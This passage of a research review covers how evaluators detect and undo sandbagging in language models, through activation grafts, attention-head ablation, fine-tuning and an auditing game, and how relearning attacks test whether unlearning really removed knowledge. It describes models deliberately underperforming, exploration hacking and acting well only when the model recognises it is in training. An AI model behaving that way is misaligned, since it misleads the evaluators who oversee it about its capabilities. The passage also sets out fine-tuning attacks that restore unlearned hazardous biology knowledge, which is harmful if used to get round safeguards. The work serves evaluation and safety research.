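In an ordinary password lock, most of the residual stream stays usable, and the signal along v makes the model answer badly. Circuit breaking instead disturbs the whole state at each of a series of layers. According to Tan and colleagues, each of those layers writes the signal and affects the answer in the same step, so nobody can correct the signal before it influences the answer. A graft repairs one number out of thousands, and the next layer disturbs the state again.

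Le and colleagues had found the same limit in their own circuit-broken models, where the graft recovered −11% of the gap. They also tried more elaborate corrections that adjusted the whole state. One matched the honest states to within 1% along the direction that the lock depended on, but still recovered nothing. The correction was fixed in advance, and later layers undid its effect.

In unlearning terms, circuit breaking had suppressed the ability in these models without removing any of it. With the password, their accuracy was within four percentage points of the original model's, and removing the weights that circuit breaking had added brought back the ordinary lock. Tan and colleagues' second intervention, the context graft, lets the model draw on stored internal data from a prompt containing a password. It restored full accuracy in the circuit-broken models too.

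The reference graft succeeds on nearly all ordinary locks, so an evaluator who had only that graft would take its failure on a new model as decent evidence that the model was not withholding answers. That inference would always be wrong for a circuit-broken model.

### Switching off attention heads

All the work on the graft described so far comes from the three researchers behind it, so evidence from another group is useful. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to steering in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They studied attention heads, the thousands of components in a large model that carry information from one token to another.

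Niyigaba and colleagues borrowed a method from neuroscience, where researchers map which brain regions tend to be active together. They mapped a model's attention heads the same way, once while it answered honestly and once while it sandbagged on instruction, and sorted the heads into groups that normally vary together. Sandbagging weakened the links within these groups in all four models they tested, with each of four sorting methods. Rewording the honest prompt had a much smaller effect, and so did asking for random answers or refusals in the two models where they checked this.

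They then switched off a small share of the heads, the ones whose links had weakened most. This raised the accuracy of a sandbagging Mistral model with 24 billion parameters from about 24% to 53% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Accuracy was 22% when they switched off the same number of random heads, and 33% with noise injection. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, switching off the selected heads raised accuracy from roughly 17% to 61%. When the models were answering honestly, it lowered their accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points in the main experiment.

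The size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate check on the same Mistral model with all 13,228 MMLU test questions, the gain was between 12 and 18 points, compared with the 29 points above. When Niyigaba and colleagues instead trained small adjustments to the selected heads on four correctly answered questions, accuracy reached 71%, up from the 53% achieved by switching the heads off. Four questions can hardly have taught the model much of what MMLU covers, so switching the heads off had left much of its knowledge hidden.

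All of these figures come from models following an instruction to sandbag, which is the easiest kind of underperformance to disrupt. On password-locked and circuit-broken models, switching off heads improved on simple prompting methods by less than 1.5 percentage points. Only the trained adjustments made a large difference on those models. Niyigaba and colleagues also say they have not established a causal link between the weakened connections and sandbagging. The heads they found might be either carrying out the sandbagging or responding to it.

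The results from Niyigaba and colleagues and from the graft both indicate that sandbagging leaves a measurable trace inside the model, and that changing a small part of the computation can undo much of it. The results differ on how hard it is to recover withheld answers from circuit-broken models. In one of the methods they tested, Niyigaba and colleagues wrote the first words of the model's answer to commit it to answering correctly. This produced a slightly higher score on one of the two circuit-broken models from *The Elicitation Game* than on the version with only a password lock. Circuit breaking evidently protects against some methods much better than others.

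### Doing without an honest state

Every result with the graft so far has required honest runs to copy from, which limits the graft's use in an audit. As Niyigaba and colleagues point out, an evaluator who knows a model's password does not need to elicit anything. The evaluator can put the password in the prompt and read off the score.

Two to five pairs of honest and dishonest runs were enough to find the direction, so even a few honest answers could be useful. A model that underperforms only when it recognises a test might answer honestly in a setting that doesn't look like one. But the honest and dishonest runs have to come from the same kind of sandbagging. When Le and colleagues took a direction from models they had instructed to sandbag and applied it to models with a fine-tuned lock, it recovered about 0%. The directions for the two kinds of sandbagging were almost at right angles.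 An auditor therefore can't instruct a model to sandbag and use the resulting internal changes to undo a different kind of sandbagging that it may have learned in training.

To work without the password, Niyigaba and colleagues wrote the start of the model's answer and used its behaviour from that point as a stand-in for honest behaviour. That behaviour is only partly honest, which may be one reason why switching off heads had so little effect on the locked models.

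Correct answers are a more successful substitute for honest runs. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) constructed a direction from questions with known answers and the locked model's own activations. With 40 questions, average accuracy on ARC-Easy across six locked models rose from 5% to 85%. Fine-tuning on the same questions reached 88%, and the honest models scored 92%. Those averages correspond to an R of about 0.92, close to what grafts from honest runs achieve.

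Correct answers alone don't rule out that the method might be teaching the model instead of unlocking it. Teaching is unlikely with 40 questions and a single direction, since the test questions were new and accuracy also rose to 68% on OpenBookQA, from which the researchers had used no questions. The concern was justified when they used only one known answer, because on one locked model, a direction built from a single question made the model give that question's letter for 65 of 100 test questions.

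The new directions had almost nothing in common with those from honest runs. Tan and colleagues measured the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and found a median size of 0.05, compared with about 0.01 for two random directions. The constructed direction even unlocked two models on which the honest one had failed completely.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the sticky-note picture. If the instruction to underperform sat in only one place, an edit at right angles to it should not remove it. The likely explanation is that many different edits have the same effect on the answers. Forty questions with four options each impose at most 160 conditions on a direction with 3,584 adjustable numbers, which leaves room for many alternatives. Grafting along the direction v is one way to change the behaviour, but its success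 doesn't prove that the model normally uses v.

### Could steering restore dangerous knowledge?

Anyone using these methods to get around a safeguard would need access to the model's activations, which in practice usually means open weights. An attacker with that access could fine-tune the model instead, and Le and colleagues claim only that the graft matches fine-tuning, so steering gives the attacker little new ability. Steering does take less compute than fine-tuning, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

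Someone steering an unlearned model would also need examples of it answering honestly, from which to take a direction. Researchers train a password-locked model to answer honestly when given the password, but an unlearned model has no password. Its developer has tried to make it fail on the chosen subject under every prompt, so there may be no prompt that produces honest answers. The original model, from before the unlearning, could supply them, but anyone who has that model has no reason to use the unlearned version.

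Known correct answers might fill the gap, as they did for the six locked models, but nobody appears to have tried this on an unlearned model. Steering adds no knowledge, so it could not restore a subject that unlearning had really removed. If the unlearning left the knowledge intact but hidden until a signal appears, as an ordinary lock does, steering might well succeed. If it disturbed the model's states throughout, as circuit breaking does, the fixed edits tested so far would probably fail.

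The form of the answer is another obstacle, as it was for noise, because nearly all of the strong results come from questions that the model answers with one letter. The best evidence on longer output comes from Le and colleagues, who locked four models so that they wrote poor programs like those of a weaker model, then ran the programs to see whether they worked. In three models specialised in code, the graft recovered between 92% and 105% of the gap. In a general-purpose model it recovered 39%, and it also lowered the model's normal programming score, measured with the password, by 22 percentage points. The results from the three code models may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because their locks were fairly weak and zeroing alone undid much of the effect in two of them.

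The graft worked less well when Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to sandbag while writing freely. The signal was now spread over the text as the model produced it, instead of appearing at a single point before the answer. In three of the four models they could test, they found no graft that restored the ability and kept the writing fluent.

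## Can fine-tuning expose a sandbagging model?

Unlike noise and steering, fine-tuning involves showing the model new material to try to recover a hidden ability. The tester gives the model correct answers and trains it to produce more like them. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this in 2024, when they introduced password-locked models, and found that the models needed surprisingly few examples.

### One good answer is often enough

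The researchers locked models on five tasks: writing programs, solving competition maths problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, answering multiple-choice questions, and a toy task that applies simple functions one after another. They then fine-tuned each model on correct answers without the password.

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the locked model's hidden ability, and training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. Recovery on the multiple-choice questions, from MMLU, took a few hundred demonstrations. On the task of explaining mistakes, recovery was incomplete with reference explanations as demonstrations but nearly complete with demonstrations from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate, so the source of the demonstrations can matter more than their number.

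The recovery also spread between subjects. A model trained on one category of maths problems did as well on the other categories as one trained on all of them. A model locked on both maths and programming improved at both after training on demonstrations of only one. This happened even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on poor answers like those they already gave without the password. This should have changed nothing, yet scores rose slightly on two of the four main tasks. The effect is far too small to explain the main results, but it means that a slight rise after fine-tuning may have little to do with the content of the examples.

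### Why so little training can work

A password-locked model can already answer well, so fine-tuning only has to make it do so by default. One worked maths problem can therefore be enough, even though it could not teach a model to solve thousands of others.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, put this idea into mathematical form. Imagine two people with identical copies of a model. Both have a list of questions, but only Alice has the answers, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She compresses each answer using the model's own predictions. An answer to which the model gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so an even guess among four options costs 2 bits and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. After each answer, both people train their copies on it in exactly the same way. The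 total cost of sending n answers is

MDL = Σ −log₂ p_(i−1)(y_i | x_i), summed from i = 1 to n,

where x_i is a question, y_i is its answer, and p_(i−1) is the prediction of the model after training on the answers before it. MDL stands for minimum description length. Some of this cost would remain even with the fully trained model, because it still makes mistakes. Subtracting that part gives the excess description length:

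EDL = MDL − n · L_test,

where L_test is the average cost per answer when the finished model meets new questions. The EDL measures how much useful information training has moved from the examples into the weights.

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, which takes 2 bits per answer, and after 100 examples both need only 0.1 bits. The first model reaches 0.1 bits after five examples and stays there, so its EDL is 5 × (2 − 0.1) = 9.5 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100, so its EDL is about 95 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the first model probably had the ability already, while the second probably had to learn it.

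The measure also helps explain why MMLU took more examples. The answer to a four-option question carries at most about 2 bits for a model guessing evenly, while a complete program carries far more. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest much the same reason, and add that a single letter is easier to memorise.

A low EDL doesn't prove that an ability was hidden, because some new skills also take little training to learn. Donoway and colleagues point out that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind a task. If the rule is simple enough, a model may learn it from that example. They also note that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability and misuse it, whereas having to teach a model the ability is a higher and more predictable barrier.

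### The auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked, but an evaluator has to work that out. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues published an auditing game that tested whether people could. The UK AI Security Institute ran the game with researchers from FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and the AI developer Anthropic.

A red team of three or four people built five models and chose the tests. A blue team of about the same size had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. A referee enforced the rules. Every sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given its password. An honest model could not score more than five points below the model it was built from. The red team could give any model strange but harmless behaviors to attract suspicion.

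The blue team received the weights, the test transcripts and a small model known to be honest, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The rules forbade them to compare the five models with one another or to work out which original each came from, because the exercise was meant to imitate an audit of a single unknown model. To win, they had to estimate at least a 90% probability of sandbagging for every sandbagging model and at most 50% for every honest one. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

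The blue team had nearly succeeded in an easier trial game. They gave one of the two sandbagging models a 91% chance of being a sandbagger, largely because its programs contained obviously deliberate errors, such as dropping the last row of a table. They gave the other 49%, and no honest model more than 30%. The first sandbagging model had been trained on answers written under an instruction to make mistakes, and the second on real mistakes by weaker models. The red team used the second method for both sandbagging models in the final game.

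The final game had two phases with the same five models. The percentages below are the blue team's overall estimates of how likely it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had built | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest; overuses double negatives and repeats the answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbags across most of the tests | 25% | 96% |
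| Maple | Honest; sometimes changes language while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking exercises; has the same habits as Baobab | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest; a copy of the reference model padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. They relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and classified only Oak correctly. They were confident that Cedar was the one model fit for release. Cedar had learned to match a weaker model's probabilities for each next word, so its mistakes looked like the honest mistakes of a weaker model. (Probes on its activations did point to deception, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on them.)

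Prompting mostly misled the team. They expected the right prompt to improve a sandbagging model more than an honest one, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did, even with prompts unrelated to the task. The team also found Yew's poor results suspicious because they assumed it should be more capable than the reference model, when it was actually the reference model with extra layers.

In phase two, the team got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, but they were not told how they had done so far. They could use up to sixteen demonstrations per test from a stronger model, but used only one at a time because they expected a single example to raise an honest model's score less. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team correctly reversed their verdict on it. They also cleared Maple, but they wrongly cleared Oak, which they had classified correctly in phase one. They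 finished with two correct classifications out of five, slightly below the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Lack of time was part of the problem. The blue team did not manage to train any model on the hacking exercises, the only test on which Oak was sandbagging, and did not train Yew at all. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training Oak on one demonstration raised its score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points. They believe this result would have persuaded the blue team, though they already knew which model to look at when they ran the experiment.

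The blue team's verdicts are more informative than its exact percentages. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated the percentages to meet the winning conditions, and two estimates of 49%, just under the limit for an honest model, do look tactical.

### Recovery without a diagnosis

Fine-tuning restored performance very well. One correct demonstration of the test in question unlocked Cedar during the game and Oak after it, and Cedar always ended up above the score it reached with its password. Detection was hard because honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the small reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks. Judging by its score with the password, Cedar was withholding only 8 points on GPQA Diamond, so an honest model can gain more than a sandbagging model hides.

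A gain after fine-tuning can have four sources:

gain = ability withheld + ability not shown for innocent reasons + new skill + luck.

A model's score can rise after training on a demonstration even if the model was not sandbagging. An honest model may misread the format of a test or give up too early, and a good example can correct that. The example may also teach something new. In the game's tic-tac-toe test, the opponent always replied in the same way, so the demonstration contained a series of moves that the model could repeat. Most models, honest or not, went to nearly 100%. Putting a French dictionary in a translation prompt has the same fault. Luck can also raise the score, because the blue team tested each model at several stages of training and kept the stage with the largest gain. Picking the best noised model inflates results in much the same way.

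Oak's results illustrate how a gain from fine-tuning can have several sources. Oak scored 28% on the hacking exercises by default, 41% with its password and about 63% after training on one demonstration. The original Llama model, before the red team changed it, scored 56%. The password accounts for 13 of the 35 points gained from training. The next 15, which bring Oak up to the original model's score, may be ability that it lost or stopped showing as a side effect of the red team's training. The last 7 could be new skill or luck. An auditor who attributed all 35 points to sandbagging would overstate it almost threefold.

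As with noise, the higher score helps evaluators judge how dangerous a model could become, whatever caused the gain, because anyone who can fine-tune the model could get the same result. The exception is a test that gives away its own solution, as the tic-tac-toe test did, because a higher score on it is weak evidence of general ability. To accuse a developer or a model of deception, an evaluator has to determine how much of the gain came from ability the model was withholding, and the blue team found no reliable way to do that.

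Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, in the near term, developers fine-tune on the evaluated task to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they have detected it. Developers still need to know if a model has begun to hide abilities by itself, because the same tendency could affect work that nobody is testing. Detecting sandbagging would also help them check whether the fine-tuning had been thorough enough.

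### Training that failed

The blue team hoped that training on one test would remove sandbagging on others. This worked for Cedar, whose score on the hacking exercises rose by 17 points after training on a demonstration from GPQA Diamond. But the honest reference model also improved on some tasks after training on others. A programming demonstration raised its score on some reasoning tasks by 10 points, as much as a demonstration of those tasks did. A gain on a different test therefore did not prove sandbagging.

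The method failed for Oak. Training on reasoning problems raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not change its hacking score, so the blue team cleared it.

In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, recovery spread easily between subjects, probably because those models were locked on every subject involved. Training on correct maths answers countered what the model had learned to do without the password, and the effect carried over to programming. Oak already answered reasoning questions as well as it could with the lock in place, so training on correct reasoning answers had no sandbagging to undo. If this is right, a model that sandbags on a single subject is hard to unlock without demonstrations from that subject, and an evaluator may not know which subject to choose.

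Anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with requests it would normally decline, also failed. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's test scores improved and most got worse. Earlier studies had unlocked some models this way, but Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training examples much closer to the tests, which makes recovery more likely but also makes honest models more likely to improve. It is also unclear why the method would work on a model like Cedar, which never refuses and simply gives worse answers.

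### When nobody can supply the right answer

The best results all depend on correct demonstrations. Evaluators can write or buy these for school mathematics, but may be unable to for open-ended research or tasks where the model outperforms the available experts. Even good answers may not suit the model. Taylor and colleagues warn that reasoning models often develop their own way of working through a problem, and that training them on another model's answers could disrupt it.

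Fine-tuning restores less of a model's hidden capability when the demonstrations come from a weaker model. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from the less capable Llama 7B, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed well short of what they could do with the password. More examples did not close the gap. The locked models probably surpassed Llama 7B because they couldn't copy all of its errors and fell back on their own knowledge. The researchers point out that this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A low score after that kind of training could still understate what the model can do.

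If evaluators can recognise a good answer but not write one, they can use reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the model attempts many problems, the evaluators keep the best attempts, and the model trains on those before trying again. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes this way. It worked much less well for maths, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that was so bad at the subject that there was almost nothing to reward. Starting with a little training on mediocre demonstrations often helped.

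The arithmetic shows how severe this problem can be. If a model gets each problem right with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Each round in these experiments had 640 attempts, and the model trained on the best 64. With p = 1%, a round would almost certainly contain at least one correct answer, and would contain about six on average. With p = 0.01%, the chance of getting at least one falls to about 6%, and the model would train on a lone correct answer alongside 63 wrong ones.

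A model that wanted to keep an ability hidden could exploit this by failing almost every time, which researchers call exploration hacking. It could also perform well whenever it recognised that it was in training, so that training had nothing to correct, and then sandbag elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues raise both possibilities but did not test them. Their models had no such strategies and had only learned to give worse answers without the password.

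If nobody can judge the answers either, evaluators would have to train the model on tasks they can check and hope that it also makes an honest effort on the rest. Oak is a discouraging precedent, because its honest effort on other tasks did not carry over to the one it sandbagged.

### What password locks leave out

Fine-tuning created the password locks, so it may be unusually good at removing them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this using a task of chained functions. They locked some models after ordinary training and trained others from the start to behave differently with and without a password. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same level of performance, but the total was still small. This offers limited reassurance, since the models had only 18 million parameters and the task was artificial.

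Before or during the locking, the researchers also trained the models on strong answers to the same tasks, and this recent training probably made the good behaviour easier to restore. An ability that a model picked up in general training and never displayed may be harder to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about models that underperform unintentionally than about models that sandbag deliberately.

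Models that choose to underperform might be easier to catch in some ways. The red team had trained Cedar and Oak in when to sandbag and how to do it convincingly, so they did not need to reason about either. A present-day model without such training would probably have to, and that reasoning might appear in its written working, where an evaluator could read it. A model that clearly understood what it was doing might also give itself away under questioning, which Cedar and Oak did not. However, it could notice an attempt to unlock it and adapt, which no password-locked model in these experiments could do.

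The game was too small to show how often fine-tuning would miss a sandbagging model or wrongly flag an honest one. It had one blue team and ten models across two rounds, and all four sandbagging models were built from the same Llama model. The tests also had clear right answers, which makes demonstrations and scoring easier than in much of the work that evaluators worry about.

A company determined to deceive an auditor could do more than add a password. It could try to build a model whose hidden abilities break down under fine-tuning, which Greenblatt and colleagues also did not try to imitate in their 2024 experiments. An auditor who trained such a model on correct answers might see no improvement and conclude that the model never had the ability.

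## How do relearning tests check unlearning?

Fine-tuning can also test a developer's claim to have removed an ability. In a relearning test, the tester briefly trains a model that has gone through unlearning and checks how quickly the missing knowledge comes back. Everyone agrees that the model once had the ability, whereas in a sandbagging audit outsiders may not know whether it ever did. The tester wants to find out how much of the ability is left. Researchers call the same procedure a relearning attack when someone uses it to obtain the knowledge.

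### What unlearning methods train for

An unlearning method has two aims. The model should do badly on a forget set, a sample of the knowledge to be removed, and as well as before on a retain set, a sample of everything else. Most methods combine the aims into one quantity, which training then makes as small as possible:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain.

L_forget is small when the model does badly on the target, L_retain is small when its other abilities are intact, and λ sets how much weight the other abilities get.

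The methods differ mainly in the first term. Ordinary training reduces a model's error in predicting text. Gradient difference increases this error on the forget set, by setting L_forget to minus the error, and trains normally on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a milder version that limits the increase. Some methods train the model on wrong answers. RMU instead changes the model's activations, pushing them in a random direction on text from the forget set and holding them steady on other text. Circuit breaking, against which most of the steering methods failed, also changes activations.

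These terms measure the model's outputs or some of its activations, not whether the knowledge is still in the weights. Training can therefore end in any change to the weights that gives the right values, and the easiest such change may be to hide the knowledge near the end of the network.

An experiment in *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) suggests that unlearning can easily hide facts without removing them. Kaleem taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then tried to make them forget 48 of those people. In some runs, Kaleem froze the lower layers and let unlearning change only the top ones. The resulting models must still have contained the facts, because their lower layers were identical to those of the model that had learned them. Yet they easily reached the required level of forgetting, with less damage to their general language ability than when unlearning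 could change every layer.

These models also show why a score at chance level can't establish that knowledge was removed. Kaleem compared them with models that had never learned about the 48 people and found that both kinds rarely gave the right city. If we pick one person at random from each model's results, the model with the hidden facts does better in 52% to 55% of comparisons, counting ties as half. A result of 50% would mean no difference. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, but one example is enough to show that a model can store facts and still fail like one that never learned them.

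### Reading a relearning curve

During a relearning test, the tester pauses the fine-tuning at intervals and scores the model on the forgotten subject. If the scores rise steeply with the number of training steps, the knowledge was probably still in the weights and training only made it accessible again. If the model improves as slowly as one that never knew the subject, the knowledge was more likely removed.

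A common scale makes the curves easier to compare. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses one on facts about invented authors:

y_t = (p_t − p_0) / (p_original − p_0).

Here p_t is the probability the model gives the correct answers after t steps, p_0 is the probability just after unlearning, and p_original is the probability before unlearning. A value of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The average height of the curve summarises the whole test, and one widely used unlearning method scored about 0.33. The measurements come after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and each interval counts equally, so the first eight steps determine more than half of the result. This weighting suits a test for suppression, because early recovery is the main warning sign.

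A small gain in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model resists relearning, because a model that unlearning barely affected has little to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing versions of models that start from nearly the same accuracy. A count such as "sixteen steps" also means little unless the tester gives other models the same training, because a tester can make each step change the weights by more or less.

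### Eight methods against eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested unlearning of hazardous knowledge, which they measured with the WMDP biology questions. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions from different stages of each run. They added one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65, and attacked each in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six, which they call model tampering attacks, changed the activations or the weights, and several were forms of brief fine-tuning.

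They first rated how well each method had worked before any attack. Write W for a model's accuracy on the biology questions and U for its general ability, M for the original model and M′ for the unlearned one. General ability is a weighted average of two multiple-choice tests, which count for a quarter each, and a test of longer written answers, which counts for half. The unlearning score is

S = ( [W(M) − W(M′)] − [U(M) − U(M′)] ) / ( W(M) − 0.25 ).

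The numerator is the loss of biology knowledge minus the loss of general ability. The denominator is the original accuracy minus chance accuracy. A model that has dropped to chance on the biology questions and lost no general ability scores 1, and the original model scores 0.

Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, did best. It cut accuracy on the biology questions from 0.70 to 0.26, while general ability fell only from about 0.65 to 0.64. Its score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or an almost perfect 0.96.

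The score doesn't measure whether the knowledge can return. Under the most successful tampering attack, the same model's accuracy rose by 0.40 to 0.66, recovering about 91% of the 0.44 it had lost. The table gives the results for the best version of the model from each method. The shares in the fifth column are approximate because they are based on rounded accuracies.

| Method | Unlearning score | Accuracy after unlearning | After the best tampering attack | Share of lost accuracy regained | Quality of written answers |
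|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 | – | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 91% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 102% | 0.76 |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 85% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 70% | 0.68 |
| Representation noising | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 88% | 0.71 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 84% | 0.71 |
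| Gradient difference | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 93% | 0.13 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 19% | 0.12 |

RMU held up somewhat better than rerouting, although 70% of the lost accuracy still returned. TAR, which its developers designed to withstand this kind of attack, regained only 19%. But its written answers had become very poor, and Che and colleagues found that the TAR models often struggled with basic fluency, so TAR is hardly an example of selective removal. Gradient difference did about as much damage to the model's writing, yet 93% of the lost accuracy came back, so damaging a model doesn't reliably stop it from regaining the knowledge.

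Fine-tuning attacks of at most 16 steps raised accuracy by over 30 percentage points for every unlearning method that had left the model's general ability intact. A single step raised it by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Unlearned knowledge has also come back without retraining. For example, the best prompt-only attack raised the ELM model's accuracy from 0.24 to 0.38.

The reference graft had failed against circuit breaking, so resistance to steering evidently doesn't imply resistance to fine-tuning, although the two sets of experiments used different models.

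Che and colleagues argue that developers should run tampering attacks even on closed models, because the results indicate what a clever prompt might extract. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own unpublished attacks, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the models. Most of the 65 models are successive stages of the same eight training runs, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Three underlying patterns also account for 89% of the variation in how much the eleven attacks recovered, so running all of them provides fewer than eleven independent checks.

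All the models were derived from one original model, and the researchers measured hazardous knowledge only with multiple-choice questions. Much of the recovered accuracy could also have a source other than surviving knowledge, such as new learning during the attack.

### Recovery or new teaching

If the training material in a relearning test contains the answers, or enough information to work them out, even a model with no trace of the knowledge will improve. Che and colleagues did some of their fine-tuning on material about the unlearned subject, and they had no comparison model that had never studied it. Still, it seems unlikely that this training taught the models most of what these questions cover, because the subject is broad and the training was extremely short. The gains after a single training step are especially hard to explain as new learning.

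Recovery after brief training is weaker evidence that a model kept its knowledge when that knowledge is one narrow fact. In a harmless experiment, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) planted a secret in a model and then edited the weights to suppress it. One step of training on the secret brought it back, but fifty steps on background text that never mentioned it did not. The paper concludes from the one-step recovery that the edit had not removed the secret. A probe could also still detect the secret in the model's activations, which is better evidence because the training text contained the secret and could have taught it again.

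Earlier researchers had retrained unlearned models on material that overlapped with the test. One group, for example, retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books and then tested it on questions that those books answer. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced targeted relearning to distinguish relearning from simply learning. It requires the training material to be related to the missing knowledge but insufficient to answer the test questions.

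Researchers tested relearning on facts about invented authors, which no model could have learned elsewhere. For each author, they set aside every question that mentioned one chosen book and trained the unlearned model only on the others. Before unlearning, the model completed a list of one author's best-known works with "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, it gave the nonsensical title "Tensor Law". After training on the other questions, which did not contain the missing title, it answered "Le Petit Sultan" again.

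In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn the Harry Potter books, then retrained it on excerpts that never mentioned Hermione Granger. They asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The unlearned model had answered "Emily", and the relearned model answered "Hermione Granger". After light unlearning, the missing names came back in more than 70% of cases in both experiments. Longer unlearning made recovery harder. In the invented-author experiment, success fell after about 40 relearning steps, so a tester who looked only at the end of a long run could miss knowledge that had come back earlier.

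Hu and colleagues think that training on related material helps a model recover what it unlearned, much as reminding a person of one event can bring back another. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that a shared topic plays only a limited role and that similar sentence structure matters more. If that is right, a relearning test can fail to restore the knowledge because its examples have the wrong sentence structure, even when they are on the right topic.

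### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger's test applies the same idea more systematically. They randomly split the unlearned facts into a training group, T, and a test group, V, then retrain the model on T and score it on V, whose facts are unrelated to those in T. Because both groups went through the same unlearning, training that undoes the hiding of T should also expose V if the facts in V are still in the model.

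One of their harmless datasets consists of questions about the years in which major twentieth-century events happened. They retrained models on 628 of the questions and tested them on the other 157. Because the training set contains none of the test answers, they could train for much longer than in an ordinary relearning test. A tester who uses the same facts for training and testing has to stop early, or the model will just learn the answers.

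Their headline figure of 88% needs some care. Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining).

Suppose the original model scores 70% after retraining and the unlearned one scores 62%. The recovery rate is 62/70, or about 89%. The share of lost accuracy that came back is a different measure, because it also depends on how low the model had fallen. A model that guessed on four-option questions would score 25%, which is already a recovery rate of about 36%. In Che and colleagues' experiments, TAR regained only 19% of its lost accuracy, but its accuracy after the attack was 0.36, about 51% of the original model's 0.71.

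So the 88% is not directly comparable with the 91% for representation rerouting. It is still high, and it was the lowest recovery rate for any method on knowledge from the models' original training when unlearning had lowered accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. The conclusion also held when Deeb and Roger relaxed that limit. On the historical dates, they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material. The methods' failure to remove the dates was therefore not due to the need to protect the model's other abilities.

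They also checked that the test could find facts they knew to be hidden. They trained only the lower half of a model's layers on random birthdays until the model got 98% right. Then they froze that half and applied unlearning to the upper half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays targeted for unlearning and was 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the targeted birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same kind of retraining, so the recovery cannot have come from clues in the training set.

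The birthdays also produced an exception, in which two unlearning methods resisted the test. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on birthdays, then applied unlearning in the normal way, without freezing any layers. Recovery rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%, about what guessing would produce. Only RMU still had a high rate. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts from brief fine-tuning are learned less deeply than facts from the original training and are easier to remove. They used only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason for caution about all experiments with invented people and authors. Researchers have to add those facts by fine-tuning, so success in removing them may not carry over to knowledge that a model learned over months of training.

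Failing to recover V would not prove that V was gone. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, in which case exposing T would not expose V. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, so it is unsuitable for skills. Programming problems, for instance, share so many techniques that training a model on some would teach it to solve others. Many of the abilities that worry safety evaluators are more like skills than independent facts.

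### Comparison with a model that never knew

Testers can directly measure how much the retraining itself teaches by retraining a model that was never taught the facts in the same way. This is easy with invented facts, because researchers can make a second copy of the model that hasn't been trained on them.

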